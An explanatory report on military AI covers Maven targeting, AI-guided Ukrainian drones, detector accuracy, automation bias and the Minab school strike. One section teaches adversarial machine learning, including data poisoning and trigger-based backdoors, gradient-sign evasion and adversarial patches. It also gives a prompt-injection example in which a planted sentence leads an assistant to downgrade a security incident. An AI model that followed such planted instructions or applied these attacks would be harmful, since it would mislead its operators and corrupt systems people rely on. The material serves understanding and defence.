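# Military AI as force extension and its exposure to adversarial machine learning

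## What military AI does and how learned systems can be attacked

Force extension means using artificial intelligence (AI) so that the same number of people can do more military work, or do the same work faster or from farther away. This is attractive because a drone can record hours of video that somebody has to watch.

Most of the software behind military AI comes from machine learning. A training procedure derives the rules for recognising a tank from thousands of examples, instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Software made this way has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an opponent can exploit them and how a defender can respond.

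### Three kinds of force extension

Perception means finding objects in sensor data, usually with an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. A detector might mark every truck in an hour of drone video, for example. At a later step, an AI decision-support system gathers military data and proposes assessments, targets or plans to the people who decide, as the Maven Smart System does for American targeting staffs. Other machines carry out part of a mission themselves, such as a Ukrainian attack drone that steers its own final approach through jamming that would cut off its pilot.

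*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how such a drone works. Before the drone comes within range of the jammers, the pilot hands control to an image model that locks on to the target's pixels in the camera picture. In each later frame until impact, the model scores each patch of pixels by how likely it is to be the target's new position, and the drone steers towards the chosen patch. More expensive weapons have used this technique, called pixel-lock, since the 1970s. A person still picks the target, but the software flies the last stretch, where jamming used to waste both the drone and the pilot's time.

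At least five countries use or openly develop systems of these kinds, though the quality of the evidence varies a good deal. In the United States, software from Project Maven has processed intelligence for counterterrorism operations. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives all its personnel access to a language model. Ukraine flew drones with AI object tracking in 2024. Grossman and Goldman write that Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 "seemingly" let AI-enabled fires run with less human confirmation in the war with Hamas.

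Russian drones and missiles can lock on to a target automatically and keep guiding after they lose the operator's link, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute. It is less certain whether a Russian weapon has already chosen its own victims. In the opinion column *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) writes that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator picked targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. AIN cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that weapons able to choose their own targets have appeared. These reports make Dubow's account plausible but don't confirm it.

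Some self-guiding weapons contain no learned model. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, relays a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Geran drones now navigate using stored images of the terrain. This may or may not involve learning, since American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera images to stored ones in the 1980s.

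The evidence for China consists of demonstrations and research. In *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, Liang (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 state television showed the Atlas drone swarm carrying out a complete operation with its launch, command and support vehicles. In May, Kong (2026) reported in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* on an AI system that its developers say shortens the analysis of satellite images and overcomes obstacles without human help. Neither report establishes that a combat unit has the system it describes.

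### How a detector learns, and why it fails on plain images

A detector receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The detector is a large formula that turns this list into boxes and class scores, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with images in which people have drawn the boxes and labelled them "tank" or "truck". For each image, the training program compares the detector's output with the labels and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the detector does well on the training images and may also do well on new ones if it has had enough data.

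This training procedure doesn't specify features such as turrets or tracks, so the model can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would use it to recognise a tank. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard policy report, gives the example of a stop sign. The training images may cover sun, shade, night and every angle, but they can't cover all the tape and paint that somebody might add. A few pieces of tape in the right places can break the patterns the model depends on, though a driver would still recognise the sign.

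One possible explanation is that models rely on features that are useful for prediction but do not match human perception. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention this explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2).

### Attacks by stage

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the stage of the model's life when the attack occurs. The main danger during training is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Crude poisoning ruins the model's overall accuracy, which ordinary testing will usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs.

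A backdoor is harder to find because it is a behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, the first published example, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign that class to any picture containing the patch. Testing on clean pictures does not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the scene in which the trigger must appear. Some variants alter only the images and not the labels, which makes the poisoned samples harder for a human checker to spot but usually requires more of them.

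An attacker can also tamper with the model directly, for example by supplying a pre-trained model that the customer then adapts. Armed forces have reason to consider both defending against attacks on learned systems and using them. Grossman and Goldman list poisoning an adversary's data among the offensive options.

An evasion attack changes the input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. The change may be faint noise across a whole digital image or an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model fail.

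Language models have a particular weakness called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. This works because instructions and data both reach the model as text, through the same channel. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises security alerts. An attacker can make the assistant downgrade a serious incident by planting a sentence in a document it will later retrieve, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. NIST also counts a direct form, in which the user types the overriding instructions.

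To extract a model, an attacker needs only query access. The attacker collects the model's outputs and trains another model on them, a procedure also called distillation. NIST defines model extraction more narrowly, as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. Training on outputs cannot produce an exact copy, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but an imperfect one may be enough. They describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks, since the attacker can examine the copy at leisure.

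### The arithmetic of evasion

Evasion has a compact mathematical statement. Let x be the list of input numbers, y the correct label and L the model's loss. The attacker looks for a change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input i

The limit e keeps each change small, so that a person notices little or nothing. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed image, whereas an attack adjusts the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

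Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + e · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The gradient gives, for each input, how fast the loss rises as that input rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The method then changes every input by the full allowance e in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the inputs, no other change within the limit would raise it more. In real networks the loss is curved, so later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

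A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and reports "tank" when the total is above zero. Every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and a certain image of a tank scores +0.4. The attacker may change each input by at most e = 0.05, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. For a true tank the loss rises as the score falls, so to raise the loss the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5, from +0.4 to −0.1, and the model no longer reports "tank".

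With 100 inputs and the same weights, the score would fall by only 0.05, and the model would still classify the tank correctly. In general, the shift equals e times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, which is very large for images.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.016. To turn a score of +0.4 negative, the shift would have to be about 25 times as large. A detector can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still be fooled by a calculated change of the same size.

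Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. The attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent at e = 0.25, a change that people can see but that doesn't stop them from reading the digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits. Training with random noise lowered that rate only to 86.2 percent at best, while adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, lowered it to 17.9 percent. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. The common learning algorithms also lack security proofs like those cryptographers have for some ciphers, so a defence that works today may fail against a later attack.

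Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear example also explained attacks on deep networks, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called their explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its attacked version. It found more bends in the attack direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption. The recipe still works, but researchers have not settled why it works so well, and hence what kind of model would resist it.

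An attacker in the field cannot adjust each pixel in an enemy's camera, but can print a patch. The limit e does not apply to a patch, so the attacker can print any pattern that fits on the available surface. The pattern must also keep working as distance, angle and light change, so attackers compute it by averaging the loss over many simulated views. Object detectors are harder to evade than plain image classifiers because the pattern has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

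Adversarial machine learning is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently showed how to compute adversarial examples from gradients, and the gradient sign method followed in 2014. In 2017, a Google team led by Tom Brown introduced the adversarial patch, and BadNets appeared the same year. Warnings for defence readers were published from around 2019 to 2021. The Belfer Center report compared the problem to the inflatable tanks that misled German reconnaissance before D-Day. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, published Andrew Lohn's primer *Hacking AI*, which called machine learning systems "rife with vulnerabilities".

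### What the attacker knows

Both discoveries of 2013 involved white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient in the formula directly. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst case for testing defences.

A black-box attack starts with no knowledge of how the model works internally. Sometimes the attacker can submit inputs and use the model's outputs to estimate which changes help the attack. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This approach suits attacks on a commercial web service, but an enemy is unlikely to be able to query an army's targeting software that many times.

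In war, an attacker would more realistically rely on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works against a different one. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes a white-box attack on it and tries the result on the real target. This often works at least partly, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. In the digit experiments, the attack computed on the ordinary network itself caused an error rate of 89.4 percent. Examples computed on a second, adversarially trained network still caused an error rate of 40.9 percent on the first. That rate might be enough for an attacker who only wants the enemy to miss a good share of its targets, but not for one who needs certainty.

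An attacker may also have partial knowledge of a system, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. NIST calls this gray-box knowledge. It can increase suddenly if a drone comes down intact, because whoever recovers the drone may be able to extract its model.

### Attack or distribution shift

Models also fail with no enemy involved. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, as when a detector trained on summer images from a test range is flown over snow. The relevant measure under distribution shift is the model's average loss on the new kind of data, while under attack it is the largest loss an opponent can produce within some limit. Retraining on images from the snowy region should help with snow, but an opponent can respond to retraining by studying the new model and computing a new pattern.

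After a failure, it may be hard to tell whether the model made an error on its own or was attacked. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that security testers count a model error as a successful attack only if there is a feasible path for an adversary, a stated account of what that adversary can do, an observable behaviour of the model, and harm to the system's purpose. By that standard, a tank missed in fog is only a model error, and so is a tank missed under an odd paint scheme until somebody shows that the paint caused the miss.

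An opponent can also cause a shift deliberately, using mud, smoke or a tarpaulin and no mathematics. The best evidence on how real attackers behave comes from a civilian product. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the examples came from an optimisation like the one above. Battlefield opponents have more at stake and bigger budgets than phishing gangs, so they may well use more sophisticated methods, but a defender who tests only against computed patterns would miss the methods these attackers used.

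## Maven Smart System: targeting with fewer people

Maven Smart System is the software that American military staffs use to find possible targets, choose among them and send strike orders. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to run object detectors over drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Google did the early work and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the map that staffs now use. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had wanted officers to be able to click a white dot on a digital map and get a coordinate to strike.

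### One target's path through the system

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET report, lists six functions of an AI decision-support system: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. Ingesting means collecting drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units in one knowledge base. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a CSIS explainer, reports that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. A rocket launcher beside a road, for example, would enter the system as a few pixels in one of these sources.

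Generating means turning that data into something a particular user needs. An object detector finds the launcher, and the map shows a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that staff must not strike, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item that relays Bloomberg's reporting. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Even if the analyst confirms it, people still have to establish whose launcher it is and whether they may lawfully attack it. If they want to proceed, the software lists the aircraft or guns that could reach the launcher and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel.

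The enable function lets each user build a display or rearrange the workflow, so an artillery officer and an intelligence analyst can view the same launcher in different ways. The strike request then goes up the chain of command. Once a person approves it, the system automatically writes the order and sends it to the firing unit through the Army's existing artillery control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. The sharing function gives other headquarters and allies the same picture, except what they aren't cleared to see. After the strike, new images appear on the same map and analysts assess the damage.

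Much of the time Maven saves comes from bringing data together rather than from recognising launchers. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. A well-built database without AI would have removed a good part of the work of gathering data.

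Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Users can ask questions about the data in plain English, summarise documents and request possible courses of action. Manson says that the language models speed up the steps around target detection but do not find targets in images themselves. An anonymous official told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures without giving a measurement to support either.

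### Twenty people for two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. That cell, which handled targets needing a quick strike, drew on more than 2,000 people. The Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

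Probasco gives no date, measure of performance or reference for the comparison, so it might be her team's own calculation or something the Corps told them. The team worked under an agreement between CSET, an applied physics laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and the Corps, which shared data from the system. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors from June 2023 to February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

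Later sources don't add independent support, because they and the 2024 paper all rest on a single unpublished comparison. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022 and cite the 2024 paper, which doesn't contain that date. CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Whitworth (2025), who then directed the intelligence agency that runs part of Maven, said in his GEOINT Symposium keynote that the Corps had "recently" matched and even exceeded the old cell. His wording is very close to Probasco's.

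The comparison is between groups doing the same kind of work and, if Probasco is right, meeting the same standard of performance. She doesn't say whether that standard was targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. Much else differed. The 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy that hid and shot back, while Scarlet Dragon progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The Corps also had the benefit of twenty years of improvements in sensing, including direct access to satellite images that Army fire-support staffs had lacked.

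The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. At least 21 companies supported the 20 people, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Workers also had to label the training data, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Some of the labour has moved from the targeting cell to offices elsewhere. A very large saving inside the cell is plausible, but a hundredfold saving in total labour has not been established. Testing that claim would require giving two teams the same targets, sensors and deadline, letting only one use Maven, and counting mistakes as well as people.

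### Users and the Iran campaign

Maven's use has grown. Whitworth reported 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than double the number in January. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. CSIS estimates that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

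The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Defense One (2026), which drew on military fact sheets and statements. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command (CENTCOM), put the total at nearly 2,000 after just under 100 hours, as Israel National News reported, and at more than 5,500 by 11 March. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 by 6 April. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same total for 38 days of combat (Lopez, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, 2026). The Pentagon is counting targets, though some writers call these 13,000 "strikes", and one target can take several weapons.

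It is less clear how much of this the software made possible. Cooper said that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions, but he named no system, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison separates the effect of the software from that of the number of aircraft and missiles available. Caine's figures also suggest that staff had picked most targets in advance, because only 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic, meaning they emerged when aircraft were already in the air.

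Manson puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). The campaign averaged about 340 a day. Even allowing for targets that staff examined and dismissed, something other than the software probably limited the pace on most days, such as the supply of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets. Spare capacity can also create pressure to find more targets. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official says commanders work through their prepared list in about two weeks and then demand more.

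### How often the detector is right

In the most recent public tests of Maven's accuracy, held with the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Bloomberg published the numbers, but the accounts that repeat them leave out how many images the testers used, what the objects were, how long the analysts had and what counted as correct.

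That last omission matters because the figure could measure two different things. If it means that Maven found 60 of every 100 launchers present, it missed the other 40. If it means that 60 of every 100 yellow boxes were labeled correctly, the other 40 marked something else, perhaps a bus, and this kind of error can kill civilians. Under either reading, the figure doesn't measure how well an analyst and the detector perform together, which is how staffs use the system.

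Distribution shift also makes the models less accurate in terrain unlike their training data, which relied heavily on desert images. *Point, click, destroy* reports that their success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the models performed poorly in snow, so the Americans gathered new images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed when performance dropped and sometimes switched an algorithm off.

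The 2024 accuracy figures are still the most recent public ones. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth reported that the models' time lag had improved by 80 percent and that his agency had accredited two models. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts". Neither gives an accuracy figure. Computer vision has advanced enough since 2024 that 60 percent is probably out of date, but as Kane and Chaudhry complain, nobody can say publicly how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct.

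### Seventy-two seconds

Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chooses and those it dismisses. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* likewise describes this as a goal, which the Corps has not reported reaching. If a cell of 20 people did reach it, the time available would be:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds of one person's time per decision

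This assumes that all 20 people review targets without a pause and do nothing else. Before a commander approves a strike, Pentagon targeting doctrine (Joint Publication 3-60) requires checks that Kane and Chaudhry summarise as positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. These checks and the commander's decision would all have to fit into the 72 seconds. If two of the 20 were lawyers and split all the cases between them, each case would get 7.2 seconds of legal review.

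Some decisions need less time. An analyst can dismiss an obvious false alarm at a glance, and staff may have finished most of the checks on a fixed site weeks earlier. The actual tempo in Iran was also far slower than the Army's goal. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target would get almost 29 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and nearly six minutes at 5,000. The published accounts do not give the number of reviewers. The first day's total therefore does not by itself show that review was hasty. The Army's goal, however, would make careful review impossible for any target that needed it.

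Suppose that 60 percent of the boxes are right and that reviewers catch 84 percent of the wrong ones, a guess based on the analysts' score. At the higher speed of 1,000 boxes an hour, 400 would be wrong and reviewers would miss roughly 64 of those each hour. That number would fall with better detectors and rise if the reviewers were tired.

Israel's Lavender system is the closest reported case of review at such speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the magazine +972 reported that Lavender marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at 10 percent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. At that error rate, some 3,700 of them would have been listed wrongly. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. Unlike Maven's detectors, Lavender is used to identify who a person is, which a picture rarely shows.

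### Automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may not check carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows out of mostly good experience with the machine. An officer who has confirmed several hundred correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and Kane and Chaudhry write that this conditioned the operators to trust the system unconditionally. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions no longer held. The Patriot had been tested for decades and did one narrow job. Its crews also had to decide very fast, so part of the failure may have come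 from time pressure and the display rather than from misplaced trust.

Recent research concerns language models and mostly civilian users. Washington Technology describes a Wharton business school study that found people using these models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and follow the model even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite work linking heavy reliance on AI tools to lower critical-thinking scores, though the correlation could also arise because weaker thinkers rely on the tools more. None of these studies tested targeting officers working at wartime tempo.

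The soldiers who switched off failing algorithms are counterevidence, but they had used the system for months, could see the weather change and had engineers in the room to complain to. Many of Maven's newer users will have had less practice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it. A confidence score may not help them, since classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

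### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Kane and Chaudhry report 156 deaths, including 120 children; other counts range from 150 to 175.

Accounts differ on why the strike hit the school. In August, Kane and Chaudhry judged that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that investigation in a partisan newsletter. Its headline goes further than its text, which lists AI as one cause among several. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable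 failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, adds that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. The two pieces seem to draw on the same officials, so they do not corroborate each other.

Palantir could reply that its software was not at fault, and the officials' account could still be right. Software can work as designed and still display an old record, and the map can outline a school in blue only if a database behind it records a school there. A better object detector would not have helped, because a picture of a building doesn't reveal that its use has changed. A person with time to check the age of the record could have helped. If staff skipped that check because the system seemed to have done it, over-reliance on AI and outdated intelligence describe the same failure. An opponent who managed to corrupt a data feed would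 also benefit if staff didn't check the data.

The official findings might settle this, but the Pentagon has not released them. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article relays CNN's report that a related intelligence review had been delayed. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The review was still unreleased when Bloomberg reported on it in September.

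### The case for the system, and uses beyond targeting

Targeting with large staffs and elaborate procedures also killed the wrong people, as when American and NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. There is also far more imagery than people can look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. Without software to sort them, most would go unseen, including some that show civilians.

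Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If one planner moves a site to the no-strike list and another works from an older file, aircraft may bomb the site. A single shared list prevents this mistake, but any wrong entry in it reaches everyone who uses it.

They mainly argue that such software could do other jobs besides targeting. Faster targeting uses up ammunition sooner, so they propose extending Maven to ammunition supply. Planners now forecast what each artillery unit will need, collect stock reports, draft an order and arrange delivery, largely by email, voice and chat. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets and could use them to estimate future firing. If it also had live stock levels and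 a map of usable roads, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to check and send, and propose delivery routes much as parcel companies do.

The larger proposal concerns the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights. Planners agree a target list, which locks 36 hours before the flying day begins. They match weapons and aircraft to each target, fit everything into one master plan and then issue orders that specify even radio frequencies and refuelling times. Late changes are hard because each one can force others. Moving one bomber to a new target may leave its old target uncovered, its tanker in the wrong place and its escort without a job. General Tommy Franks ran into this repeatedly in 2003, when he wanted to move a few dozen known targets forward and had to wait three or four days.

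Scheduling software could work through such a cascade in minutes. An older Air Force study implies that building the master plan takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that with software it might take a few hours, including human review. They would leave the choice of weapons and the tactical planning to experienced people, and use language models only for narrow jobs such as preparing versions of the orders that allies are allowed to read.

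These forecasts rest on analogies with Maven and with parcel delivery, which doesn't normally take place under fire. Still, scheduling suits automation better than identification does, because a program can check that every aircraft in a plan has a crew, a weapon and enough fuel, but no such check can confirm that a building is a barracks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the data is a harder problem than the software, since much of it is in spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. They also expect leaders to cut people and time further once the tools work, which would leave fewer staff able to do the job by hand if the system failed.

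## Painted trucks and tyre-covered bombers: hiding from drones that recognise targets

Maven's detectors run on servers and send their results to a headquarters, whereas a strike drone carries its own detector, whose output goes to a single pilot or straight to the steering. The best-known example in 2026 is the Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan that Ukraine flies into Russian supply trucks. Its American maker, Perennial Autonomy, publishes no specifications, so Militarnyi's *American Hornet* relied on media reports and Russian studies of the wreckage.

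RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that the drone costs $6,000 and that the strike campaign reaches 200 kilometres behind the front. Other published prices run from $5,000, in The Kyiv Independent, to $12,000, in Euromaidan Press. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps gave the drone's basic range as 50 kilometres in an interview with Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Units modify the propulsion and add satellite links to extend the range to 250 kilometres.

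Each unit patrols its own stretch of road. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reposted France 24 investigation, describes how a red square appears in the video around each vehicle the detector finds. The pilot picks the vehicle and the drone dives by itself, so the pilot can look at another drone's video. The Azov officer said that this lets a unit launch several drones at once, and that sometimes one drone watches the target while another hits it.

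The drone also stays locked on its target when jamming cuts the radio link. In November 2025 Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters interviewed a pilot, call sign Mex, who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Mex said the hit would have been impossible without the guidance system. The software can also correct a rough aim, because its makers trained it on vehicles such as cars and motorcycles.

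These abilities are recent. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets. A year later the Azov officer said that a drone could recognise and attack a target without an operator. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for mid-range ones like the Hornet.

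### Hit rates with and without AI guidance

The most detailed figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit needs on average 1 ÷ 0.15, or nearly seven, drones per hit at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

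CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who had a commercial interest in the drones, and it cites no strike logs for these rates. It also counted a strike as successful if the drone landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The report describes the gain as three to four times, but its percentages could mean a gain of 3.5 to 8 times.

How much AI improves a drone's hit rate depends a good deal on who is flying. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most units flying short-range drones without AI hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. For an experienced unit at 50 percent, a rise to 70 percent would multiply the hit rate by only 1.4. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, relays a claim that AI makes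 inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, which is consistent with less experienced pilots gaining more.

The official predicted 80 percent in 2024, developers have claimed the same figure for their products, and a Russian Telegram channel credits the Hornet with "above 80%". None of these claims comes with a count of launches and hits. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian drone commander who had tested one such system called the results inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from its background, and he rated skilled pilots higher.

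Commanders told NV, a Ukrainian magazine, in July 2026 that the Hornet had increased successful strikes tenfold in some areas. The Hornet also has a longer range, a low price and a nearly silent motor, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. AI guidance very probably helps, most of all for new pilots under heavy jamming, but the public evidence doesn't show exactly how much.

### Who authorises a strike

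A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. The Azov officer described the same policy but added that the whole process can run without human involvement if necessary, so Ukraine's requirement for human approval is a rule rather than a technical limit. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet can select a truck without a connection to its pilot. The manufacturer declined to comment.

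If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has picked a truck, a person has made the decision but can no longer call off the attack. If the link fails earlier, the policy implies that the drone shouldn't attack at all. No outside body has published a check of what the drones do then. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still described battlefield drones in July as flown by remote human operators.

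The success of the Russian countermeasures, too, depends on how closely the pilot is watching, because a pattern that confuses a detector may not confuse a person looking at the same picture.

### From tyres to stripes

Around August 2023, car tyres began to appear on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers. They were most likely meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera picture with a stored image of the target, according to *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026). Tyres change how the aircraft's surface looks, so it matches the stored image less well. Such a seeker can work without a learned model, so the tyres may at first have had nothing to do with machine learning. In the same period, Russia also painted warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes.

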